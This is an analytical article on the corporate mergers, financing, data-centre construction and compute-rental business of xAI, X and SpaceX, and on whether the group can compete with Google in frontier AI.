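# xAI, X and SpaceX: can a group of Musk companies compete with Google in frontier AI?

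## How xAI, X and SpaceX became one company

xAI is an American artificial intelligence business that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them, which first came out that November. Since February 2026 xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. So has X, formerly Twitter, the social network that Musk bought in October 2022. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, which remains a separate company. Google is the obvious rival to measure this group against, since it too has its own data centres, models and consumer products, and designs its own chips as well.

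xAI aims to be a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the best available level of ability. That takes a great deal of compute: the chips, power and data centres that labs use for training (making a model) and for inference (running the finished model for its users). xAI built much of its own compute, at unusual speed, in the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis.

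A vertically integrated company owns successive stages of making and selling a product, which in AI are chips, data centres, models and applications. A conglomerate is a group of businesses in different industries under one owner, whether or not they supply each other. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes the AI business as vertically integrated. That is a fair description of Colossus, Grok and X, except that the chips come from outside suppliers. It fits rockets and satellite internet less well, because their main link to Grok in 2025 was Musk.

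### Two mergers with Musk on both sides

On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X entirely with its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion minus $12 billion of debt, nearly all of it from the Twitter purchase). X's owners received 2.776 xAI shares for each of their own. At those valuations, they owned about 29% of the combined $113 billion company.

Ten months later, on February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, including X. The deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Eligible staff could instead take $75.46 in cash per xAI share. Dividing that cash price by the exchange ratio gives about $527 per SpaceX share, or about $105 after adjusting for the five-for-one split in May.

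Musk held a majority of the votes in all three companies, an arrangement accountants call common control. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer and seller bargain over the price, so it is some evidence of what the business is worth. Musk controlled both sides of each deal, so neither price came from arm's-length bargaining. Too high a price for xAI would have moved wealth from SpaceX's other shareholders to xAI's, and too low a price would have done the reverse.

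Because the companies were under common control, SpaceX combined them at their old book values and restated earlier years as if they had always been one company. Its accounts therefore do not record the $250 billion as the cost of an asset. SpaceX also does not publish separate accounts for xAI or X, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the combined loss comes from Grok and how much from the social network.

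Nobody outside the group had to agree to the exchange ratio, but the share prices behind it had some outside support. The $75.46 for xAI was exactly what investors had paid in its last funding round, the Series E, which had raised $13.5 billion by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the telecoms company EchoStar, which Musk does not control, agreed to take SpaceX stock at $42.40 a share (adjusted for the later split) in part payment for radio spectrum. The merger used a SpaceX price two and a half times as high, while xAI's share price had about doubled between its last two funding rounds. If anything, the ratio looks less generous to xAI's holders than these earlier prices would have justified, though the EchoStar deal was five months old, a long time for a company growing as fast as SpaceX.

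Holders of xAI and X shares made large gains on paper. An investor who had paid $11.97 for an xAI share in the Series B round held $75.46 worth of SpaceX stock at the merger price, and one who had paid $21.65 in the Series C had more than tripled their money. The gain for X's former owners can only be estimated roughly. New investors put about $26 billion into xAI between the two mergers. If that is subtracted from xAI's $250 billion price in the SpaceX merger, the 29% share of X's former owners comes to about $65 billion, twice the $33 billion at which X was valued when it merged with xAI.

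X and xAI also gained an owner that could borrow at lower rates. X's largest loan cost 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate, and xAI had issued notes at 12.5%. SpaceX had to refinance these debts quickly because taking them on had put it in technical default on its own credit line, though its banks later waived the default. In March 2026 it took out a $20 billion bridge loan at no more than 1.75 points over the benchmark. It used $18.9 billion of this, including $1.2 billion in early repayment penalties, to pay off five X and xAI loans, which replaced the remaining debt from the Twitter takeover with SpaceX's own borrowing.

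xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The business is the same under all three names, and xAI is still the clearest.

### The stock market listing

SpaceX priced its initial public offering at $135 a share on June 11, 2026, and raised $75 billion from about 556 million shares at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX to debut on Nasdaq at 1.77 trln USD valuation* (2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, opening at $150 and closing around $161, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026).

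This was the first time a broad market of outside investors had priced the combined company. At $135 a share, everyone who had swapped xAI stock for SpaceX stock in February was up another 28%. That price is better evidence of value than any that Musk's companies had agreed among themselves, but it covers the whole company. It doesn't show what xAI would sell for alone, or whether investors would have paid more for SpaceX without it.

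The investors who bought shares in the offering got very little control over SpaceX. The company has two main classes of stock. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX expected Musk to hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering, almost all of them through Class B. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, the new investors paid $75 billion for about 4% of the shares and less than 1% of the votes. Musk can elect the whole board. SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some corporate governance requirements, and it planned to use the exemptions.

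Under the terms of the bridge loan, SpaceX had to use the proceeds of a listing to repay it within six months. Unless SpaceX refinanced first, more than a quarter of the money raised from the public was due to go towards repaying this loan, which had replaced the debts of X and xAI.

### Where the money came from

SpaceX reports its results in three segments, including Connectivity, which is essentially its satellite internet service Starlink, and AI, which combines xAI and X. The AI label can be misleading because substantially all of the segment's 2024 revenue came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing at X.

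| 2025, $ billion | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| AI (xAI and X) | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| Total | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

Starlink mostly did not pay for Grok in 2025. xAI was still a separate company then, and the table combines their results retrospectively. Starlink also could not have covered the AI segment's needs. Its segment earned $7.2 billion before depreciation and share-based pay, and had about $3 billion left after its own capital spending. On the same basis, the AI segment needed about $14 billion.

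Investors and lenders covered the gap. In 2025 xAI sold $17.9 billion of preferred stock to buyers outside the merged group, and the AI companies raised another $16.1 billion in loans and similar financing, some of which repaid older debt. SpaceX also contributed before the merger, holding about 55 million shares from xAI's Series D round, worth roughly $2 billion at the issue price.

Some of the financing came through Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, which leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts. Payments over the life of the leases total $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. SpaceX books the first two leases as debt because they are in substance loans against the hardware. It paid Valor $885 million in 2025 and another $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026.

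The merger changed who carries the risk of funding Grok, because Musk can now pay for it from Starlink's earnings without persuading new investors. SpaceX has one pool of cash and, according to its prospectus, can shift spending between segments as its priorities change. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment lost $2.5 billion, twice what Starlink's segment earned, and spent more than two and a half times as much on research as a year earlier. Those figures predate the contracts under which xAI rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

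Musk's pay now depends partly on AI. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced an earlier xAI award with 302 million restricted shares. They vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, starting at $1.065 trillion, and completes data centres off the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year.

### Tesla stays outside

Tesla is listed separately and has its own shareholders. Musk is its chief executive but owned only about 20% of it in November 2025. A transfer between Tesla and xAI can therefore benefit one group of shareholders at the other's expense, unlike a transfer between Starlink and Grok, which have the same owners. Each transfer between Tesla and xAI needs a contract, which raises the question of whether the price was fair.

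Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest $2 billion in xAI. xAI merged with SpaceX before the purchase was completed, so in March Tesla received SpaceX shares instead, at the merger price. After the stock split, Tesla owned 18,990,195 shares, about 0.15% of SpaceX, which is too small a stake to tie the two companies closely together. The shares were worth $2.56 billion at the listing price, about 28% more than Tesla invested.

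xAI and SpaceX buy far more from Tesla than Tesla buys from them and X. According to the prospectus's section on related-party transactions, xAI bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. Nearly all of this was spent on Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries for storing electricity. SpaceX itself bought $147 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, including $131 million of Cybertrucks at full list price. That year xAI received $2 million from Tesla, and X sold Tesla about $4 million of advertising. SpaceX says the terms of its own agreements with Tesla are no worse for it than those an unrelated party would offer, but it does not say this about xAI's agreements.

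So far, Tesla has mattered to xAI as a battery supplier and a small investor. In March 2026, the two companies announced a more ambitious project, a chip factory called Terafab that they plan to build together.

In October 2026 Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX were exploring a full merger, which would remove the boundary between them. It would be the largest corporate merger ever, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge*. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that both boards had set up special committees to examine the idea, and that a deal would dilute every shareholder's holding except Musk's.

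A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would need approval from the holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Not voting would therefore have the same effect as voting no. If Musk still has about 20%, he needs the holders of roughly another 30%. Chittum (2026), in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn't Elon Musk*, identifies those shareholders as the main obstacle. The companies had not agreed on terms by Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said, "We have not yet reached agreement, and we cannot guarantee that we will" (quoted in Tiarsmith, 2026, *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"*).

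## The main views on whether the group can match Google

Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns almost every stage of an AI business. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and uses it to train and run its Gemini models, as Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization* explains. Google Cloud sells access to the chips and the models. Google also puts Gemini into products that billions of people already use, including its search engine, YouTube and the Android phone operating system. The separate Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

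Google's older products pay for much of this. In the third quarter of 2026 search brought in $63.4 billion, 12% more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, so renting out AI infrastructure is now a large source of profit too.

Even so, Alphabet's profits no longer cover its construction costs, so it too now depends on investors, although it has far more profit than SpaceX to raise money against. It made $51.4 billion of capital investments in the quarter, about $9 billion more than its operations generated in cash, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. In June it had raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares. Alphabet expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and its latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that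 run past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

### Musk's version of each layer

The Musk group has a counterpart to most of these layers: the Colossus data centres, the Grok models, X as a consumer product and Starlink as a source of cash. The main gap is in chips. In August 2026 Musk said that SpaceX was "exclusive to Nvidia", the leading maker of AI chips, because he thought Nvidia's newest design was the best available (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion*). SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by then, up from 0.4 a year earlier.

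The table compares the two companies' finances. The SpaceX figures come from Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, and exclude Tesla.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 127.6 | 14.6 |
| Revenue from the main older business | 63.4 (search) | 5.2 (mostly Starlink) |
| Revenue from cloud or AI | 30.7 (Google Cloud) | 7.6 (AI segment, including X) |
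| Operating profit | 40.6 | 2.8 |
| Capital spending | 51.4 | 19.6 |

SpaceX's finances had improved greatly since the losses of 2025. Starlink's segment earned $2.4 billion of the operating profit, which leaves about $0.4 billion from rockets and AI combined. The AI segment had lost $1.26 billion in the previous quarter.

But SpaceX's capital spending was seven times its operating profit, while Alphabet's was 1.3 times. SpaceX can sustain this for a while, since it had about $100 billion in cash in August and had raised another $25 billion from bonds. Analysts expected its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX would still spend less in 2028 than Alphabet plans to spend in 2027.

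Terafab, the factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build, would give the group its own chips. The chipmaker Intel joined the project in April 2026. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, about 700 times SpaceX's total capacity that summer. SpaceX disclosed in its June prospectus that it and Tesla had agreed only on a "general framework", with no timetable, milestones or budget.

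The plan has become more definite since then. In August, SpaceX and Tesla committed an initial $16.8 billion to a plant in Grimes County, Texas, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). The total could reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*. But in October, Frank's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) still called it a "proposed facility". If it works, Terafab would let the group manufacture its own chips, while Google relies on outside manufacturers to make the TPUs it designs. But SpaceX doesn't yet have a chip of its own in large-scale use, as Google does.

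Few analysts compare the two groups directly. Analysys Mason's *SpaceX IPO* (2026) is devoted to SpaceX's AI segment, but its published outline lists no comparison with Alphabet. The clearest exception is the investor Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management. In April 2026 he argued that SpaceX was building the only "sovereign AI", meaning a company that owns its model, chips, data centres and delivery network, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Is Building The World's Only 'Sovereign AI'*. He called Google "the closest proxy".

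Google looks closer to the goal today by Munster's own test. SpaceX relies on Nvidia for its chips and leases some of them through Valor. It has a satellite network, which Google lacks, but people can already reach Gemini over any internet connection, so it is unclear how much the network helps Grok.

### SpaceX's case for owning the physical stack

SpaceX made its own case in the prospectus. By the "physical stack" it means chip manufacturing, data centres and power. Its measure of success is the cost per token, a token being the small unit of text or image that a model processes. The argument has five steps:

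1. Chips, data centres and power limit the growth of AI, so whoever controls them will decide its future. The shortages already exist, but the conclusion is a forecast.
2. More compute makes AI better. This has good support: the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 gave better answers when they had more time to work on a problem.
3. SpaceX builds data centres faster and more cheaply than most of the industry. Its speed is on record. On cost, it claims to be well below industry benchmarks but gives no figure.
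4. Its own chips, and solar power in orbit, will reduce its cost per token. This is a forecast.
5. Cheaper tokens allow more training, larger models and longer reasoning, which make the models better and attract more users. This is also a forecast, and it assumes that rivals' costs don't fall just as fast.

The fourth step looks weakest. SpaceX treats cost per token as depending on the model, the hardware and the energy supply, and it expects an advantage only in hardware and energy. A rival could cancel out that advantage with a model that needs less computing for the same answer. SpaceX also currently buys the same Nvidia chips as other companies, while Google can use its own TPUs without paying Nvidia's profit margin. If owning the stack makes tokens cheaper, Google should already be benefiting more than SpaceX.

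Energy is also a small part of the cost of computing. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026), the technology blogger Martin Alderson estimated that powering the 300 megawatts of Colossus that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost about $160 million a year at grid prices, or roughly 1% of the rent. Energy would be a larger share of SpaceX's own costs, but the chips cost far more, so free solar power would do little to make tokens cheaper.

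Some evidence favors SpaceX. In August 2026 it charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for a new Grok model, according to the newsletter The Signal. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for its Sol model, and Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable. The newsletter also judged that Grok had caught up with OpenAI's models only months after xAI had lost all its founders, roughly as one would expect if compute matters more than particular researchers. The low prices are weaker evidence, because SpaceX may have been selling at a loss to win users. Its AI segment was still losing money in the previous quarter.

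### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX plans to extend its lead by putting data centres in space. It said in its prospectus that it expected to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", and in August Musk said the first launch would come in 2027. The satellites would run on solar power, and Starlink would carry their data to the ground. SpaceX expects solar panels in orbit to generate more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on Earth.

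In *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space*, Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery makes the best independent case for putting data centres in orbit. He imagines each satellite as a single rack of chips, linked to the others by laser, so nobody would have to launch a whole building. One of Nvidia's large racks draws up to 135 kilowatts, and he estimates that the largest Starlink satellite already handles about 25 kilowatts. That makes a rack in orbit a big engineering step but not an absurd one, though each would need more than 200 square metres of radiators to shed its heat.

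Thompson thinks such satellites would suit AI agents that work for hours without a person waiting, because slow responses matter less for them. He accepts that building on the ground is cheaper and easier, other things being equal, so his case for orbit depends on power shortages and local opposition making sites on Earth too hard to find.

SpaceX's goal is to deploy 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which by its own figures means putting about a million tonnes into orbit annually. All its Falcon rockets had launched about 7,400 tonnes by March 2026. Starship, its new and much larger rocket, is meant to carry 100 tonnes at a time, so the goal would take about 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. SpaceX made 35 launches of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, including the first Starship mission to earn revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in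 Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX warns in its prospectus that orbital computing relies on unproven technology and may never be profitable.

Even if orbital compute works, it may not help Grok much. Thompson expects training to stay on chips with very fast connections and sees orbit as a place for inference, which is also the use SpaceX emphasises. Satellites could then make Grok cheaper to run at scale without improving the model. They could just as easily run other companies' models, and Thompson thinks SpaceX might become the dominant supplier of extra compute "even without xAI".

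### A good builder that is becoming a landlord

Alderson thinks xAI is much better at building data centres than at making models. He says it is starting to look like a "datacentre REIT with a frontier lab attached". A REIT, or real estate investment trust, owns property and collects rent. xAI's tenants are Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. In June 2026, Alderson estimated that their payments would cover the roughly $40 billion cost of building the data centres in about 18 months, before running costs and depreciation, if the contracts lasted that long.

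He takes the group's skill at building data centres seriously. Large AI projects elsewhere were running late and chips were scarce, so anyone with working data centres could charge a great deal for them. But he suspected that demand for Grok had fallen well short of xAI's plans, leaving the company with spare capacity. Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, also asked whether xAI was leaving the frontier race. Dotan (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, described a "bolted-on frontier AI lab" inside a company that wanted to become one of the world's largest data centre operators.

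SpaceX's accounts since then mostly support Alderson. In the second quarter of 2026, one customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That was about $1.5 billion, equal to nearly 60% of the AI segment's revenue. The segment's revenue almost tripled again in the third quarter, and SpaceX attributed the year's growth mainly to new cloud contracts, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok.

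However, a company can rent out compute and still have a leading model. Google does both, and earns a 36% operating margin on its cloud business. SpaceX can also end the Anthropic agreements at 90 days' notice and take the capacity back for Grok. If SpaceX had given up on models, it would be unlikely to pay $60 billion for Cursor, whose staff were due to work on Grok.

The better argument for the landlord view starts from Thompson's estimate that Anthropic would probably make three times as much revenue from the capacity as it pays in rent. If Grok could attract that kind of demand, SpaceX would do better to keep the chips. Renting them out suggests that Grok couldn't, at least in mid-2026.

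Renting computing capacity to AI labs carries its own risk. The analyst Craig Moffett, as reported by EconoTimes, thinks the AI boom will eventually need paying customers outside the technology industry. Without them, AI labs may be unable to keep paying such high rents. SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from outside the technology industry.

### A way to finance xAI

A more sceptical view is that the mergers mainly served to cover xAI's losses and give its investors stock they could eventually sell on a public market. On this view, the businesses have the same owner but largely unrelated products, since people can use Grok without SpaceX's rockets or satellite internet.

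No analyst appears to have made this whole argument in print, though several have made parts of it. In an analysis of SpaceX's prospectus, the investor Tomasz Tunguz called the company an "AI-era conglomerate" in which Starlink "funds the enterprise". Thompson noted that adding xAI and X had turned SpaceX's small profit into a large loss. In *Four theories about the SpaceX - xAI merger*, Gary Marcus called the official explanation, that the deal was a bet on computing in space, "dodgy".

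M.G. Siegler, in *AI in the Sky*, takes the opposite view, that SpaceX, xAI, X, Tesla and perhaps Cursor are parts of one company that Musk has been assembling all along. That may well describe Musk's intentions, but the clearest technical link between rockets and Grok is orbital compute, which is so far only a plan.

The financing argument is more useful for explaining the mergers than for predicting their results. If compute decides who leads in AI, the ability to raise tens of billions of dollars is an advantage, whatever the motive for the merger. Starlink's role in financing the group is also shrinking. Its segment's third-quarter operating profit would have covered only about a seventh of the AI segment's $16.4 billion of capital spending, so most of the money had to come from customers, lenders and shareholders.

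### Owning against renting

A lab may not need to own its compute, data or distribution, because it can rent compute, license data and sell its models through other companies' products. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity from SpaceX, and in August 2026 The Signal ranked two of Anthropic's models above the new Grok. Anthropic's core business is "very profitable", according to Thompson's summary of its listing documents on Stratechery's *SpaceX* page, though he adds that competition may eat up the profits. A lab that rents can also switch to better chips or a cheaper supplier without writing off its own data centres.

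The usual argument for integration is that it removes the need to deal with outside suppliers. Contrary Research argues that an AI company with its own data, distribution and hardware spends less on winning customers and depends less on the big cloud companies. Suppliers can raise their prices or withdraw, and they are more likely to do so when they compete with their customers. In its prospectus, for example, SpaceX presents its freedom to take capacity back from Anthropic as an advantage of their deal. A lab that lost several hundred thousand chips at 90 days' notice might struggle to replace them in a shortage.

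Relying on others had already caused problems for Anthropic. Alderson recounts that before the deal, Anthropic had so little spare capacity that it tightened subscribers' usage limits at busy times of day. Owning data centres would have helped only if Anthropic had started building them years earlier, before it knew how fast demand would grow.

Companies that own their compute still depend on others. SpaceX relies on Nvidia for chips and would lose a large part of its revenue if it lost Anthropic. Google, the most integrated company in the industry, still had to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX in 2026. It also owns a stake in SpaceX, so it benefits if its rival does well. Owning compute is most valuable when there isn't enough to rent, as in 2026. If supply catches up, renters will have more choice, while owners will still have to pay for their buildings.

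The disagreement depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether owning compute has given xAI better models than it could have trained on rented machines. SpaceX's argument depends on this being true, but Anthropic's success and Alderson's doubts about Grok both count against it. The second is whether X, Tesla and Cursor supply Grok with data and users that a rival could not get by contract. If they don't, the group is more like a well-funded conglomerate than a second Google.

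## Colossus: fast construction, trouble in use and rental to rivals

xAI built its data centres very quickly. It brought the first cluster of Colossus 1 online in 122 days in 2024, and the first cluster of Colossus 2 took 91 days. In its prospectus, SpaceX compares this with about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land.

### How xAI saved time

Musk heard that a new data centre would take 18 to 24 months to build, so xAI looked for an empty building instead. It chose a Memphis factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020, and worked with the hardware companies Dell and Supermicro to install 100,000 Nvidia chips there.

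The site's grid connection supplied only 8 megawatts, and the cluster needed about 150, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines. The 150-megawatt connection came in November 2024, when the cluster was already running. xAI also installed 168 Tesla Megapack batteries, which can smooth out the swings in power demand caused by thousands of chips starting and stopping together.

SpaceX's comparison is not like for like, because the two-year benchmark starts from bare land, while xAI started with a finished shell and didn't wait for full grid power. The 122 days also cover only xAI's first cluster. It would be fairer to compare xAI with another company that converted a factory and generated its own electricity. Still, rivals could have bought empty factories too, the first cluster was larger than the 100 megawatts in the benchmark, and xAI doubled it to 200,000 chips about three months later. xAI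 seems to have been unusually fast, though probably by less than SpaceX's figures suggest.

There is also some evidence that xAI built cheaply. An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX later removed the figure. The article also says that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, but that spending can't include the chips. Colossus 1 has roughly 700 chips per megawatt, so $2.7 million per megawatt would come to less than $4,000 a chip, and chips of this kind sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Alderson's estimate of about 18 months, before running costs, is more realistic.

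### Turbines and permits

xAI at first ran its turbines without air-quality permits. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 of them at Colossus 1, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, used manufacturers' data to estimate that they emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases form smog, and the group said the site was probably the largest industrial source of them in Memphis. At a public hearing that month, people living nearby described chronic respiratory problems.

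xAI replied that the turbines were temporary and complied with the law. The county health department's position initially helped the company, because it regulated gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines at the site. Then in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency announced that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use.

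That announcement rules out the method xAI used to start quickly, so the 122 days may be hard to repeat at a new site that has to wait for a permit or grid power. The announcement doesn't show that xAI broke the law in 2024.

### Why Colossus 1 suited Grok badly

SpaceX says in its prospectus that it was the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale coherent training cluster. In a coherent cluster, the chips are connected closely enough to work on one training run as a single machine. Large training runs need this because each chip does part of a calculation and exchanges results with the others, and the next step can't begin until the slowest chip has finished.

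A June 2026 Bloomberg report, summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), was less flattering. SpaceX ran into delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Colossus 1's network was ageing, and its chips came from different Nvidia generations, while the newer data centres use only Blackwell chips.

Each of these problems slows Colossus because its parts have to wait for one another. In mid-2025 Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the much faster GB200s. If one training run used all of them, the GB200s would spend much of their time waiting for the slower chips unless engineers divided the work very carefully. Distance adds to the delay, since a signal takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fibre, compared with one or two microseconds inside a building. Joint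 training across sites is harder to engineer but still possible, since Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

Huxiu's *合计700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information, gives a similar account. It says the mix of chips hindered Grok's training so badly that xAI moved the work to Colossus 2, leaving much of Colossus 1 idle. Both accounts rely on unnamed insiders, but they agree on the mixed chips, and xAI did move its training.

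Bloomberg's account also raises a question about the gigawatt claim. According to the prospectus, Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1.0 gigawatt. Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 0.3 of that, which leaves about 0.7 for Colossus 2. Running a full gigawatt as one machine would have required connecting the two sites, and Bloomberg says that kind of connection caused trouble. SpaceX may be using "gigawatt-scale" loosely.

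SpaceX also says it has "sufficient capacity" for both Grok and its tenants. The first public version of the prospectus described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The June version refers instead to "a portion of the compute capacity". Both wordings are consistent with Bloomberg's report, because chips that are awkward for training can easily go unused.

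They can still be very useful for inference. A chatbot request needs only a small group of chips, so a data centre can send some requests to H100s and others to GB200s without making either wait. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive. Colossus 1 could therefore be well suited to running Claude, Anthropic's family of models, even if it is poorly suited to training Grok.

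### The rental contracts

SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic in May 2026. In June, it signed contracts with Google and Reflection AI, a startup that makes open-source models. The table shows the main terms.

| Tenant | Monthly fee at full rate | Nvidia chips | Runs until | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original terms | $1.25 billion | about 325,000 | May 2029 | after three months |
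| Anthropic, amended terms | about $3.1 billion | – | 2029 | from January and March 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | about 110,000 | June 2029 | after December 31, 2026 |
| Reflection | $150 million | – | end of 2029 | after three months |

Anthropic's original fee comes to about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.30 an hour, and Google's comes to about $8,360 a month, or $11.50 an hour. These rates aren't directly comparable. About two-thirds of the chips in Anthropic's original deal are in Colossus 1, where most are older H100s and H200s, while Google may be getting newer ones. The contracts also include different amounts of other equipment, such as processors, memory and storage. The rate per chip also depends on whether GB200s are counted as modules or as GPUs, since each module contains two GPUs.

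According to Huxiu, if SpaceX failed to deliver the agreed chips by September 30 or within a one-month grace period after that, Google could cancel the deal or pay only for the chips it received.

According to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026), Reflection rents Nvidia GB300 systems at Colossus 2. Its payments should total about $6.3 billion. Nvidia, SpaceX's chip supplier, reportedly invested around $800 million in Reflection in 2025, so part of the demand for SpaceX's data centres comes from a customer that Nvidia helps to finance.

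The problems at Colossus 1 cannot explain all this renting, because SpaceX has been renting out some of its best equipment as well as the older hardware that gave xAI trouble. Anthropic's original agreements covered about 100,000 chips at Colossus 2 in addition to the roughly 220,000 in Colossus 1, and Reflection's chips are also at Colossus 2.

Even more important, SpaceX and Anthropic have expanded their deal. In May Musk called it a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term "as I thought we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. By October the companies had agreed to a longer commitment. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports a total of up to $120.5 billion, citing Anthropic's listing documents. The original terms would have brought in about $45 billion. Unless Anthropic agrees, SpaceX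 cannot take the capacity back before April 2027 under one agreement, or before about the end of May under the other.

Anthropic may not need SpaceX for the whole term. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes Anthropic's short-term compute as a costly bridge to longer contracts with suppliers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic could leave well before 2029 if those suppliers' data centres open on time and demand slows, but it will need SpaceX more if they open late.

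### What the rent has done to the accounts

In the third quarter of 2026, the AI segment made an operating profit of $431 million, its first as part of the public company, on the $7.56 billion of revenue that Gerut reported.

About two-thirds of that AI segment revenue came from one customer. SpaceX's filing lists it as "Customer B" and attributes 34.5% of the whole company's revenue to it, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Reflection should have paid another $450 million, which leaves roughly $2.1 billion for X, Grok, Cursor and Google's early payments combined. The segment earned $0.8 billion in the first quarter, before any of these rentals, so revenue from its own products may have grown a good deal, though part of the increase came from buying Cursor in August.

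The segment's profit is small given how much new rental income it has. Between the first and third quarters, its quarterly revenue rose by $6.7 billion, but its operating result improved by only $2.9 billion. The other $3.8 billion went on higher costs, including running the data centres, wear on the chips, and work on Grok and Cursor. The segment's capital spending was over twice its revenue, so SpaceX is putting the rental income, and much more, into further construction.

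At full rates the contracts would bring in about $12.5 billion a quarter, not far below the company's total third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it was not substantially dependent on Anthropic, because it could easily find other customers for the capacity during a shortage. That was plausible in 2026, but it would be much less so if several large data centres opened at once, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to leave.

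### Where Grok stands

None of this has put Grok in first place. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. According to the International Business Times, Musk said on November 10 that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks below Fable in Anthropic's range. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

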